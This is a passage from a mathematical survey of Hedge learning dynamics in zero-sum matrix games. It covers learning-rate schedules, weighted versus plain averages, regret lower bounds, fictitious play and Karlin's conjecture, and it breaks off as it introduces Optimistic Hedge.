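| Schedule | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
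|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant rate for that number of rounds | 0.215 | 0.021 | 0.0021 |
| $t^{-1/4}$ | 0.223 | 0.041 | 0.012 |
| $t^{-1/2}$ | 0.317 | 0.036 | 0.0041 |
| $t^{-3/4}$ | 0.565 | 0.144 | 0.043 |
| $1/t$ | 0.967 | 0.513 | 0.349 |

The schedule $1/t$ converges too slowly to be practical, since its bound would take about $3\times10^{21}$ rounds to fall to 0.1. The bound for $1/\sqrt t$ is within a factor of two of the bound for the tuned constant rate at a million rounds, and after 10,000 rounds it is 0.036, well below the bound of 0.058 for doubling. Tuning $c$ helps only slightly, as the best value for 10,000 rounds, about 1.37, lowers the bound to 0.034.

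### Why the weights must match the rates

The update multiplies the payoffs of round $t$ by $\eta_t$ and adds them to the log-ratios, where they stay. Call this the step-by-step update. All the bounds above are for the weighted average, in which round $t$ has weight $\eta_t$. To see what other weights do, give round $t$ the weight $\omega_t$, multiply the one-round change in relative entropy by $\omega_t/\eta_t$, and sum. For any comparison strategy $p$ this gives

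$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t=1}^T \omega_t (p-x_t)^\top A y_t \;=\;& \frac{\omega_1}{\eta_1}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,x_1) + \sum_{t=2}^T\left(\frac{\omega_t}{\eta_t}-\frac{\omega_{t-1}}{\eta_{t-1}}\right)\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,x_t) \\
&- \frac{\omega_T}{\eta_T}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,x_{T+1}) + \sum_{t=1}^T \omega_t\,\delta^x_t .
\end{aligned}$$

When $\omega_t = \eta_t$, the differences in the middle sum are all zero and we recover the earlier regret identity. If $\omega_t/\eta_t$ falls over time, the differences are negative and can only lower the regret. But if the weights are constant and the rates fall, the differences are positive, and they multiply relative entropies that have no upper limit. The relative entropy from any $p$ to the uniform starting strategy is at most $\ln m$, but the relative entropy from an action to the current strategy can be very large once the player has almost abandoned that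 action.

A two-action example shows how much damage this can do. A learner uses $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt t$ for 10,000 rounds. In the first 3,333 rounds, action 1 has payoff 1 and action 2 has payoff 0. In the remaining 6,667 rounds, the payoffs are reversed.

After the first stretch, the log-ratio of action 1 to action 2 is about 114. Each later round lowers it by between 0.017 and 0.010, so it is still about 29 at the end, and the learner would not reach even odds until about round 13,200. The learner has therefore played action 1 almost the whole time and earned about 3,332, while always playing action 2 would have earned 6,667. The regret is about a third of the number of rounds, as it is for any large $T$ if the switch comes after $T/3$ rounds. Switching after a quarter of the rounds raises the regret to nearly $T/2$.

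The weighted regret, by contrast, is about 0.9, or 0.0045 per unit of weight. With weights $1/\sqrt t$, the rounds that favoured action 1 total 114 and those that favoured action 2 total only 85, so action 1 was the better choice by this measure, and the learner hardly ever left it.

Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Scale-Free Online Learning*, proved that this failure is general by constructing, for any number of actions and every $T \ge 120$, losses on which the regret is at least $T/6$. Their algorithm adjusts its rate to the size of past losses, and since the largest loss in every round of the construction has size 1, it reduces to step-by-step Hedge with $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt t$. They also proved that algorithms in the same family have regret of order $\sqrt T$ if the distance measure used in the update is bounded over all pairs of points, but relative entropy on probability distributions is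 unbounded.

The adaptive weights in Zhang's algorithm follow the same principle. Each player updates a learning strategy every round and plays a running weighted average of these strategies. The weight $a_t$ on the round-$t$ learning strategies in that average also multiplies the exponents in both players' next update.

### Equal weights in self-play

In these counterexamples, an opponent chooses the losses freely. Two Hedge players facing each other produce a much narrower range of payoff sequences, and equal weights still work in many games.

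Suppose a game has a fully mixed equilibrium and both players use the same decreasing schedule. Their total relative entropy from equilibrium rises by at most $\eta_t^2/4$ per round. Since the equilibrium gives every action positive probability, a bound on the relative entropy also limits how small any probability can become, and hence how large any log-ratio can be. Let $K_T$ be the largest absolute log-ratio for either player through round $T+1$. It grows no faster than $\sum_t \eta_t^2$, so it grows at most like $\ln T$ for the schedule $1/\sqrt t$.

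Each round's payoff difference between two rows is the change in their log-ratio divided by $\eta_t$. Summing these changes by parts, from uniform starts, shows that the total payoffs of any two rows differ by at most $2K_T/\eta_T$. Against the plain mean of the column player's strategies, all rows therefore earn nearly the same:

$$\left|(A\hat y_T)_i - (A\hat y_T)_k\right| \;\le\; \frac{2K_T}{T\,\eta_T}, \qquad \hat y_T = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T y_t .$$

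The same holds for the column player's costs. Because the equilibrium is fully mixed, $x^*$ earns the row player exactly $v$ against every column strategy. So if all rows earn nearly the same against $\hat y_T$, they all earn nearly $v$, and the gap of the plain means is small. For $\eta_t = c\,t^{-a}$ with $a$ below 1, the bound falls at the same rate as the one for the matched weights, up to a constant that depends on the game and can be large because it contains one over the smallest equilibrium probability. The argument does not cover actions that no equilibrium uses, since their log-ratios have no such limit.

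At $a = 1$ the bound no longer falls, because $T\eta_T$ stays equal to $c$. Equal weights also fail in self-play. With $\eta_t = c/t$ in Matching Pennies, the sum of the squared rates is finite, so play stops spiraling outward and settles into an orbit around half and half. The players keep circling because $S_T$ still grows without limit. Each circuit takes a fixed multiple of the rounds played so far, so the plain mean consists mostly of the latest circuit or part of one, and it circles too. For small orbits, the plain mean deviates from half and half by about $1/\sqrt{1+c^2/4}$ times as much as the iterates do, or 89% as much for $c = 1$. The average with weights $1/t$ counts every circuit equally and converges, but only at the rate $1/\ln T$.

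### The cumulative update

Hedge also has the form that Balsubramani's players use, in which the current rate applies to all past payoffs. From a uniform start, let $G_{t,i} = \sum_{s=1}^{t}(Ay_s)_i$ be the total that row $i$ would have earned so far, and set

$$x_{t+1,i} = \frac{e^{\eta_{t+1} G_{t,i}}}{\sum_k e^{\eta_{t+1} G_{t,k}}} .$$

Call this the cumulative update. It differs from the step-by-step update only when the rate changes, and a falling rate now shrinks the influence of old payoffs as well as new ones. The log-ratio identity becomes

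$$\ln\frac{x_{T+1,i}}{x_{T+1,k}} = \eta_{T+1}\,T\,\big((A\hat y_T)_i - (A\hat y_T)_k\big),$$

which contains the plain mean $\hat y_T$ in place of the weighted average. The learner in the two-action example would now return to even odds in round 6,667, as soon as the totals are level, and would finish with a regret of about 4 where the step-by-step learner's was 3,335.

Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, gives a short proof of the regret bound. In the notation used here, it follows a soft version of the largest total,

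$$M_t(\eta) = \frac1\eta \ln\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\eta G_{t,i}}\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of actions. This quantity lies below $\max_i G_{t,i}$ by at most $(\ln N)/\eta$. It changes in two ways:

1. When the payoffs of round $t$ arrive, $M_t(\eta_t)$ exceeds $M_{t-1}(\eta_t)$ by $\ln Z_t/\eta_t$, which is the player's expected payoff plus the curvature term $\delta_t$.
2. When the rate then falls from $\eta_t$ to $\eta_{t+1}$, the soft maximum falls or stays the same, because $M_t(\eta)$ never decreases as $\eta$ grows.

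Start from $M_0 = 0$ and add up all the changes. The soft maximum after $T$ rounds is at most the player's total payoff plus the sum of the curvature terms, and Hoeffding's lemma limits each of those to $\eta_t/8$. Therefore

$$\max_i G_{T,i} - \sum_{t=1}^T x_t^\top A y_t \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta_T} + \frac18\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t .$$

With $\eta_t = \sqrt{4(\ln N)/t}$, each of the two parts is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{T\ln N}$, so the regret is at most $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for every number of rounds $T$. Chernov's note improves the constant in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook. The textbook's proof adds more to the bound for each change of rate and gives $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$ plus a small constant, which is about 41% larger than the bound above.

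If both players use this update, each with the schedule that suits their own number of actions, the plain means satisfy

$$\mathrm{gap}(\hat x_T,\hat y_T) \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{\ln m}+\sqrt{\ln n}}{\sqrt T}\qquad\text{for every } T.$$

The players can use different learning-rate schedules here. Both regrets count every round once, so the payoffs cancel when the regrets are added, even if the ratio of the players' learning rates changes from round to round. With the step-by-step update, a changing ratio would break the cancellation.

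The bound is exactly $\sqrt2$ times the one for separately tuned constant rates and a known $T$. In the 10-by-10 game it is 0.030 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.021 for the tuned constant rate, 0.036 for step-by-step play with $1/\sqrt t$, and 0.058 for doubling. Its advantage over the step-by-step bound grows with $T$ because it has no logarithm of $T$.

For two actions, no constant $c$ in a schedule $c/\sqrt t$ gives a better regret bound than Chernov's choice, $c = 2\sqrt{\ln 2}$. *Online Mirror Descent and Dual Averaging* (Fang, Harvey and colleagues, 2020) constructs losses that alternate between the two actions for most of the game, so that the learner keeps favoring the action that is about to do badly. Near the end, one action loses in every round, and the learner takes a while to move away from it. The alternating stretch adds about $(c/4)\sqrt T$ to the regret, and the final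 stretch adds about $(\ln 2/c)\sqrt T$. The sum is smallest at Chernov's choice, where it equals $\sqrt{T\ln 2}$. These losses come from an adversary, so they don't determine the error in self-play.

### Rates that depend on the payoffs

A schedule can also respond to what happens during play. For a Hedge player who incurs losses in a game with a small value $v$, the previous section's best rate required a rough idea of $v$. Fang and colleagues analyse a rate, first proposed by Auer and colleagues in 2002, that uses the player's own past losses as the clock:

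$$\eta_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{1+\text{the player's total loss before round } t}} .$$

The rate then doesn't fall after a round in which the player loses nothing. The regret is at most $2\sqrt{L^*\ln n} + 8\ln n$, where $L^*$ is the total loss of the best fixed action. Some action loses at most $v$ per round against the opponent's average strategy, so $L^* \le vT$, and the average regret is at most $2\sqrt{v(\ln n)/T} + 8(\ln n)/T$. In the earlier example with $v = 0.02$, 10 actions and a target error of 0.01, this comes to about 4,800 rounds, compared with 1,840 when $v$ is known and 11,500 under the Hoeffding bound.

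A player may not know the range of the payoffs. Orabona and Pál set the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the sum of squared past loss sizes, so multiplying all losses by a constant leaves the strategies unchanged. For the cumulative update, this keeps the regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ when losses are at most 1, although they prove a constant of 13.3, compared with Chernov's 1. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) combines a rate of this kind with the cumulative form of Optimistic Hedge. In self-play, the plain means have a gap of order $(\ln m)/T$ times the range of the payoffs, where $m$ is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions, and neither player needs to know that range. This faster convergence comes from the optimistic correction to the update, which later sections cover, and not from the schedule alone.

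### Mirror descent and dual averaging

The two forms of Hedge are instances of two general optimisation methods. Mirror descent takes a step of size $\eta_t$ from the player's current position. Dual averaging adds up everything observed so far and recomputes the position from the starting point each time. When distance is measured by relative entropy, mirror descent becomes the step-by-step form of Hedge and dual averaging becomes the cumulative form. Yurii Nesterov introduced dual averaging in 2009 because he was dissatisfied with classical methods whose shrinking steps give new information less and less weight. This declining weight is why 3,333 early rounds outweighed 6,667 later ones in the two-action example.

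Fang and colleagues show how little separates the two. They modify mirror descent by pulling the player back toward the starting point after every step, which they call stabilisation. In one version, each log-ratio shrinks by the factor $\eta_{t+1}/\eta_t$ right after the update. Write $d_t$ for the payoff difference between two actions in round $t$ and $\ell_t$ for their log-ratio, which is zero at the uniform start. Then

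$$\ell_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_{t+1}}{\eta_t}\,(\ell_t + \eta_t d_t).$$

If $\ell_t$ equals $\eta_t$ times the sum of all earlier differences, then $\ell_{t+1}$ equals $\eta_{t+1}$ times the same sum with $d_t$ added. The stabilised step-by-step update is therefore the same as the cumulative update. The unstabilised version differs because it does not rescale old log-ratios when the rate falls.

The other version mixes the uniform strategy into the new strategy with weight $1-\eta_{t+1}/\eta_t$, which is about $1/(2t)$ for $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt t$. This version doesn't reproduce the cumulative update, but Fang and colleagues prove the same regret bound for it. In the two-action example, it would keep the probability of action 2 at or above about 1 in 13,000 after the first 3,333 rounds. The log-ratio would then be below 10 instead of 114, and the learner would reach even odds within 600 rounds of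 the switch. The doubling trick is an extreme case of stabilisation, which leaves the strategy unmixed in most rounds and resets it to the starting strategy whenever a new phase begins.

### Averages that favour later rounds

People who solve games by computer often give later rounds more weight, on the grounds that early strategies are poor. CFR+, the algorithm used to solve heads-up limit Texas hold'em poker, weights each round's strategy in proportion to the round number.

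Gao, Kroer and Goldfarb (2019), in *Increasing iterate averaging for solving saddle-point problems*, prove that weights $t^q$ are safe for several methods whose plain averages already have a gap of order $1/T$. These include a family of primal-dual algorithms, in which one player responds to an extrapolation of the other's latest move, and Mirror Prox, in which both players take a trial step and then compute the real step from the payoffs at the trial point. For the basic primal-dual algorithm, the gap after $T$ rounds is at most

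$$\frac{(q+1)\,\Omega}{T},$$

where $\Omega$ is the largest distance between two points of the strategy space, in a measure that also includes the step sizes. So linear weights at most double the guarantee, and quadratic weights triple it.

The proof multiplies a one-round inequality by $t^q$ and sums by parts, as in the formula for general weights above. The growing weights again leave positive multiples of the distance to the current strategy, and each of those distances is bounded by $\Omega$. On probability distributions, $\Omega$ is small for ordinary squared distance but infinite for relative entropy, so the theorem doesn't cover Hedge-type updates.

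In Gao and colleagues' experiments, increasing weights helped far more than the theory guarantees. They generated random matrix games with 100 rows and 100 or 300 columns, ran six algorithms with squared distance for 2,000 rounds on each, and repeated this 50 times. Increasing weights gave a smaller gap than equal weights for every algorithm, often by orders of magnitude. Averages with increasing weights also beat the final iterates. With increasing weights, the basic primal-dual algorithm and one variant overtook CFR+ on these games. The same variant also beat CFR+ on the small poker game Kuhn, but CFR+ stayed ahead of it on the larger Leduc poker. Gao and colleagues recommend $q = 1$ or $q = 2$.

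These methods differ from Hedge in a way that matters here. Their iterates approach equilibrium, so later strategies are better ones. Hedge's iterates spiral outward when the equilibrium is fully mixed, so the later strategies are worse. The Matching Pennies run from earlier, with a constant rate of 1 and a start at 0.7 and 0.4, shows the effect:

| Rounds averaged | Gap with equal weights | Gap with weights proportional to $t$ |
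|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.274 |
| 9 | 0.226 | 0.264 |
| 13 | 0.126 | 0.266 |
| 17 | 0.099 | 0.254 |

Linear weights give more weight to the second half of the cycle, where both players' strategies are also further from half and half, so the deviations no longer nearly cancel.

Hedge players can still favour later rounds with a guarantee, if they raise the learning rate to match. The general bound holds for any positive rates that the players share, including increasing ones. Suppose both know $T$ and use the step-by-step update with $\eta_t = c\,(t/T)^q$, so that the weighted average has weights proportional to $t^q$. For large $T$ and the best $c$, the bound is

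$$\mathrm{gap}(\bar x_T,\bar y_T) \;\lesssim\; \frac{q+1}{\sqrt{2q+1}}\,\sqrt{\frac LT} .$$

With linear weights, this bound is about 15% above the bound for the best constant rate, and with quadratic weights it is about 34% above. In the 10-by-10 game, the gap after 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.025 with linear weights, compared with 0.021 for the best constant rate.

The cumulative update achieves the same without a known $T$, because it separates the weights from the rate. The player multiplies the payoffs of round $s$ by $s$ before adding them to the totals, and uses the rate $\sqrt{12\ln N}\;t^{-3/2}$ in round $t$. Chernov's argument, with Hoeffding's limit adjusted for the larger payoffs, then bounds the regret in which round $s$ has weight $s$. This bound is again about 15% larger than the one for equal weights. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum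 Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) uses such weighted totals, with an optimistic correction, in games that move between states. Early payoffs in those games depend on poor estimates of the value of later states, so the players have a reason to give them less weight that doesn't exist in a fixed matrix game.

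## Is the guaranteed error the true error?

All the bounds so far are upper bounds, and how close they come to the true error depends on the opponent. Against an adversary, nobody can improve on Hedge's regret bound. But when both players use Hedge, the error at a constant learning rate can fall far below the bound.

### What an adversary can force

Suppose an adversary tosses a fair coin for each of $N$ actions in every round, and an action's payoff is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Any learner's expected payoff is 1/2 per round, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. When $N$ and $T$ are large, the luckiest action after $T$ rounds has a total payoff about $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$ above $T/2$, so the learner's average regret is about $\sqrt{(\ln N)/(2T)}$. This is exactly Hedge's guarantee when the player tunes the learning rate to $T$.

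Daskalakis and colleagues conclude that adding up two regret bounds can't yield a faster rate than $1/\sqrt T$ in a game. They also point out that this method may give a loose bound, since fictitious play converges in self-play despite having no such regret bound against an adversary.

In self-play, some games do have an error of the order of the start-up term $L/(\eta T)$. One example has $m$ rows and $m$ identical columns, with payoff 1 in the first row and 0 in all the others. Because the columns are identical, the gap is the average probability that the row player gives to the other rows. From a uniform start, that probability in round $t+1$ is $(m-1)/(m-1+e^{\eta t})$. Summing over many rounds gives at least $(\ln m)/\eta$, up to a vanishing correction, so the gap is at least about $(\ln m)/(\eta T)$. At the best rate for a known $T$, this is $\sqrt{(\ln m)/(8T)}$, a quarter of the guaranteed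 $\sqrt{2(\ln m)/T}$. So no proof can improve the tuned bound by more than a factor of four for all games.

A larger rate would shrink the error in this game. In the bound, only the overreaction term $\eta/4$ grows with the rate, so the next question is whether overreaction really adds that much error in every round.

### Matching Pennies over the long run

Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the log-odds of heads for the row and column players in Matching Pennies, with payoffs of 0 and 1. A player with log-odds $a$ shows heads more often than tails by $\tanh(a/2)$, so the Hedge update is

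$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \eta\tanh(b_t/2), \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t - \eta\tanh(a_t/2).$$

The identity for this game from the section on the exact size of the error gives the gap of the averages as

$$\mathrm{gap}(\bar x_T,\bar y_T) = \frac{|a_{T+1}-a_1| + |b_{T+1}-b_1|}{2\eta T}.$$

A real floor under the gap would require the log-odds to travel a distance proportional to $T$. To see how far they actually travel, follow the total relative entropy from half and half, which in these variables is

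$$E = \ln\cosh(a/2) + \ln\cosh(b/2).$$

To first order in $\eta$, one round changes $E$ by $\tfrac12\tanh(a/2)\cdot\eta\tanh(b/2) - \tfrac12\tanh(b/2)\cdot\eta\tanh(a/2)$, which is zero. The second-order change is

$$\frac{\eta^2}{8}\left[\frac{\tanh^2(b/2)}{\cosh^2(a/2)} + \frac{\tanh^2(a/2)}{\cosh^2(b/2)}\right].$$

This is never negative, so play spirals outward. It is tiny when both players are nearly certain of their choices, because $\cosh^2$ is then very large. Once play has moved far out, the energy grows appreciably only while one player is switching from mostly heads to mostly tails, or back.

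Far from the centre, $\ln\cosh(a/2)$ is close to $|a|/2 - \ln 2$, so a curve of constant energy is nearly a diamond, $|a|+|b| = R$. Each log-odds changes by almost exactly $\eta$ per round, and one side of the diamond takes $R/\eta$ rounds. At a corner, one player's log-odds pass through zero in steps of $\eta$ while the other player stays nearly certain. Adding up the growth over these steps gives

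$$\sum \frac{\eta^2}{8\cosh^2(a/2)} \;\approx\; \frac{\eta}{8}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{da}{\cosh^2(a/2)} = \frac{\eta}{2},$$

and since $R$ is about $2E$ plus a constant, every corner raises $R$ by $\eta$.

After $K$ corners, $R$ is therefore about $\eta K$, and the next side takes about $K$ rounds. The total time is about $1+2+\dots+K \approx K^2/2$, so by round $T$ the players have passed about $\sqrt{2T}$ corners. Hence

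$$|a|+|b| \approx \eta\sqrt{2T}, \qquad\quad \mathrm{gap}(\bar x_T,\bar y_T) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2T}}.$$

Each switch adds half a payoff unit to the two players' combined regret, whatever the learning rate. Switches become rarer as play goes on, with only about 141 in 10,000 rounds. The general bound instead allows for up to $\eta/8$ of regret per player in every round, as if each player were always in the middle of a switch.

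This is an asymptotic estimate, not a theorem. It replaces a sum with an integral, ignores the starting point, and requires $\eta\sqrt{2T}$ to be well above 1. The table compares it with the bounds for play that starts close to half and half.

| Rounds | Estimated gap | Bound at $\eta = 1$ | Bound at $\eta = 0.1$ | Bound at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
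| 10,000 | 0.0071 | 0.250 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.0012 |

The estimated error is about 60% of the best guarantee, $\sqrt{2(\ln 2)/T}$. The estimate applies to any moderate constant learning rate, so the rate can be chosen without knowing $T$. At a rate of 1, the guaranteed error never falls below a quarter of the payoff range, but the estimated error keeps falling as $T$ grows.

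Smaller rates take longer to reach this regime. Near the centre, the energy grows by a factor of about $1+\eta^2/4$ per round, so for roughly the first $1/\eta^2$ rounds the players circle the equilibrium at an almost constant distance and the gap falls like $1/(\eta T)$. With the best rate for a known $T$, the game ends at about this stage. By then, the energy of play that starts near half and half has quadrupled, so its distance from equilibrium in log-odds has only doubled.

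### The proved lower bound

Chen and Peng (2020), in *Hedging in games*, proved that two Hedge players can't in general do better than regret of order $\sqrt T$. In their proof, each player has two actions and starts from the strategy $(0.4, 0.6)$. For every sufficiently large $T$ and every constant learning rate, even one chosen to suit $T$, there is a game in which at least one player has regret of order $\sqrt T$ at some round between $T$ and $T+\sqrt T$.

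Which game it is depends on the learning rate. The paper uses losses of $-1$ and 1, so its rates are equivalent to rates twice as large on payoffs of 0 and 1. The table uses the paper's units.

| Learning rate | Game | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| At most of order $1/\sqrt T$ | The second player's loss is always 1, so that player never moves | Order $\sqrt T$ |
| From order $1/\sqrt T$ up to 3 | Matching Pennies | Order $\sqrt T$ |
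| 3 or more | Both players lose if they choose the same action and win if they choose different ones | Order $T$ |

With a small rate, the first player faces the same losses every round, $-0.2$ for one action and 0.2 for the other, and starts with probability 0.6 on the worse one. Reaching even odds takes about $1/\eta$ rounds, each adding at least 0.2 to the regret against the better action. With a large rate, two identical players in the third game jump back and forth together, so they keep choosing the same action too often. That game is not zero-sum, because both players win or lose together, so its linear regret implies nothing about the averages in a zero-sum game. The first game is not zero-sum either, but the zero-sum game above with one good row has the same start-up regret.

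The proof for Matching Pennies rests on a lemma that if the rate $\eta$ lies between $16/\sqrt T$ and 3, the total relative entropy from half and half in round $T$ is at least $c_0\,\eta\sqrt T$ for some positive constant $c_0$. Chen and Peng first show that the entropy grows each round by at least a constant multiple of $\eta^2$ times the sum of the two players' payoff variances. The entropy then reaches 20 within order $1/\eta^2$ rounds, after which at least one player always plays one action with probability close to 1. From there they count how often a player passes through even odds. When the entropy is of order $k\eta$, this happens within about $k$ rounds, and the player spends about $3/\eta$ rounds near even odds, which adds order $\eta$ to the entropy. After $\tau^2$ rounds the entropy has therefore grown by order $\tau\eta$.

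Their constant is around $10^{-10}$, whereas the diamond estimate suggests about 1.4. They wanted to find the rate, not the constant, so the two results are compatible.

A large entropy leads to large regret because it makes one player nearly certain to play one action, and that player stays nearly certain for on the order of $\sqrt T$ more rounds. The opponent drifts to the other extreme within that time, and then one of the two loses almost every round, so the loser's running total falls by order $\sqrt T$. Since some fixed action at least breaks even overall in this version of the game, one of the players must have regret of order $\sqrt T$ at the beginning or the end of the losing stretch.

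The theorem concerns one player's regret at an unspecified round in a window, but combining the lemma with the gap identity gives a stronger result. In a game with a fully mixed equilibrium, $\eta T$ times the gap is at least the increase in total relative entropy since round 1. So at any fixed rate the lemma covers, the gap of the averages in Matching Pennies is at least of order $1/\sqrt T$ at every large $T$. The diamond picture also suggests that the window is a by-product of the proof. The corners alternate between the players, so each has about half of the combined regret at all times, roughly $\sqrt{T/8}$.

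### Constant rates in other games

A lower bound of order $1/\sqrt T$ does not settle whether the gap reaches zero when the learning rate stays constant. It does in small games for gradient descent, a close relative of Hedge. Each player adds up the payoffs of every action so far, multiplies the totals by $\eta$, and plays the mixed strategy closest to the result in Euclidean distance. In Matching Pennies, the row player shows heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\eta}{2}(G_H - G_T)$, cut off at 0 and 1, where $G_H$ and $G_T$ are the totals for heads and tails. Unlike Hedge, this rule can give an action probability zero.

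Bailey and Piliouras (2019) proved the $\sqrt T$ regret bound mentioned earlier, for 2-by-2 games with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium, in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*. The bound holds for any fixed step size, so the averages converge to the exact equilibrium. They also showed that, unless play starts at the equilibrium, both players mix in only finitely many rounds. For Matching Pennies with a step size of 1, they computed the actual regret round by round and found that it grows like $\sqrt T$.

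Bailey and Piliouras's proof uses the same count as the diamond estimate. Each part of a rotation raises the energy by a roughly constant amount and takes a number of rounds proportional to the energy, so $T$ rounds contain of order $\sqrt T$ such parts. The count is easier to make rigorous here because a player who has dropped an action stays exactly still until the totals come back, and the energy doesn't change during those stretches. A Hedge player always keeps some probability on every action, so the energy rises slightly in every round. Bailey and Piliouras wrote that they were "fairly confident" that the result would carry over to other rules and larger games, but they did not prove it.

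*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* extended the analysis of gradient descent beyond two actions. It covers generalizations of Rock, Paper, Scissors in which any number of actions form a ring, and each action beats one neighbour, loses to the other, and ties with the rest. The stakes may differ from pair to pair, and both players start from the same strategy. For almost every starting strategy, a sufficiently large constant step size gives regret of order $\sqrt T$. The large step helps because it moves the players to a single pure action after one round. They then move around the ring in a fixed order, staying longer at each action as the energy grows.

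For smaller constant steps in these games, the paper proves only that the strategies eventually stay on the boundary, where at least one action has probability zero. It gives no regret bound for them. In its simulations, large constant steps gave lower regret than steps of order $1/\sqrt T$, the size worst-case theory recommends. The paper calls regret guarantees for Hedge and similar rules at constant rates an "important open challenge".

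Hedge's convergence follows from an older idea, but its speed is not known. From a uniform start at a constant learning rate $\eta$, Hedge's next strategy would have earned, against all of the opponent's past play, at most $(\ln m)/\eta$ less than the best row. Dividing by the $t$ rounds played shows that the strategy is within $(\ln m)/(\eta t)$ of a best response to the opponent's average. Hedge is therefore fictitious play with small errors that vanish over time, which game theorists call a weakened form of fictitious play.

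Measuring time by $s = \ln t$ shows why the averages converge. Round $t$ moves an average about $1/t$ of the way toward the latest strategy, so on the new scale late play looks more and more like a continuous process in which each player's average moves steadily toward a best response to the other's. Along such a path, the gap falls exactly like $e^{-s}$, because the two players' expected payoffs cancel in its derivative. Any late stretch of play resembles a path that has followed this process for a long time, starting from a gap of at most 1, so the gap must tend to zero. Wang credits Harris with a 1998 proof of this kind for fictitious play, and remarks that it gives no rate for a finite number of rounds.

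So in every zero-sum matrix game, the average strategies of two Hedge players with a constant learning rate approach the exact equilibria. Their error eventually falls below the $\eta/4$ in the bound, though how long this takes depends on the game.

### Very large rates and the speed of fictitious play

As the learning rate $\eta$ grows, Hedge puts almost all its probability on the action with the largest total payoff, and in the limit it becomes fictitious play. The general bound is uninformative once $\eta$ exceeds 4, because its $\eta/4$ term is then greater than 1. Yet fictitious play has regret of order $\sqrt T$ in 2-by-2 games, which Lazarsfeld and colleagues find implicit in Robinson's 1951 proof. Karlin's conjecture is that the corresponding rate for the gap, $T^{-1/2}$, holds in every zero-sum game.

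The conjecture has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, players may break ties between equally good actions in any way, even one that changes during play. Daskalakis and Pan refuted it in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). Their game extends Matching Pennies to $n$ actions, with a payoff of 1 if the players match. With a carefully chosen sequence of tie-breaks, the gap shrinks only at order $t^{-1/n}$. In the weak form, players may break ties only by a fixed rule or at random.

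The weak form is true for the same game. In *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) proved the $t^{-1/2}$ rate for every game in which only matching actions yield a payoff, when each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. They also showed that the rate is tight when all matches yield the same payoff. The ring games above also satisfy the conjecture, with any tie-breaking rule, if both players start the same way.

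The weak form is also false in general, as noted in the first section. The mechanism is a variation on the diamond. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a fictitious player stays on one action for a run of rounds, and each run is two rounds longer than the last, so $k$ runs take a time $t$ of order $k^2$. Each new run raises the largest total payoff by a constant, so after $k$ runs that total is of order $k$ and the gap is of order $1/k$, or $t^{-1/2}$.

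Wang couples three copies of Rock, Paper, Scissors so that the players spend a long phase in one copy, then move on to the next. The payoffs they collect in one copy undo their progress in the others, so every phase raises the largest total as much as if the players had started afresh. Phase $k$ lasts about $k^2$ rounds and raises the largest total by about $k$. After $k$ phases, the time $t$ is of order $k^3$ and the largest total is of order $k^2$, so the gap is again of order $1/k$, which is now only $t^{-1/3}$.

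Abernethy and colleagues turn this into a recursion. Each step keeps one copy of a slow game, adds $2k+3$ actions that repeatedly return the players to an earlier relative position at a higher level of payoffs, and produces a game that is one order slower. Except for a prescribed first move, the best response is unique in every round, so no tie-breaking rule can help. The proof has been checked in the proof assistant Lean. The recursion implies that no single exponent, however small, works for all zero-sum games. The paper also gives a 7-by-7 game with a gap of order $t^{-1/3}$, which has three fewer actions per player than Wang's.

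No one knows yet how slow fictitious play can be for a given number of actions. For 20 actions per player, the slowest game in the main construction has a gap of order $t^{-1/4}$, while Robinson's argument guarantees only $t^{-1/38}$. There is also no general description of the games in which Karlin's rate holds.

Hedge can also be slow in these games when its rate is large. The payoffs are fractions with a common denominator, so a unique best response always leads the other actions by at least some fixed amount $d$ in total payoff. If two Hedge players start almost certain to play the prescribed first move and use a rate that is a large enough multiple of $(\ln T)/d$, then in each of the first $T$ rounds they put nearly all their probability on the action that fictitious play would choose. Their small deviations add up to less than $d$, so the players keep following fictitious play. A Hedge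 rate that grows only like $\ln T$ can therefore leave a gap of order $T^{-1/k}$ after $T$ rounds, for any whole number $k\ge 2$.

The lead $d$ in these games is so small that the rates in question are far higher than anyone would pick. None of these papers determines whether Hedge slows down in the same games at a rate of, say, 1, where its mixed strategies blur the exact timing that the constructions depend on.

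## Can a small change to the update make the average converge faster?

In Matching Pennies, the average play of two Hedge players with a constant learning rate has an error of order $1/\sqrt T$, because their log-ratios keep growing. Optimistic Hedge adds one extra vector to the update. This reduces the error of the average to order $1/T$ in every zero-sum matrix game, with a constant learning rate that doesn't depend on $T$.

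The new rule counts the latest payoff vector twice and subtracts the one before it:

$$x_{t+1,i} \propto x_{t,i}\,e^{\eta\,(2Ay_t - Ay_{t-1})_i}, \qquad\quad y_{t+1,j} \propto y_{t,j}\,e^{-\eta\,(2A^\top x_t - A^\top x_{t-1})_j} .$$

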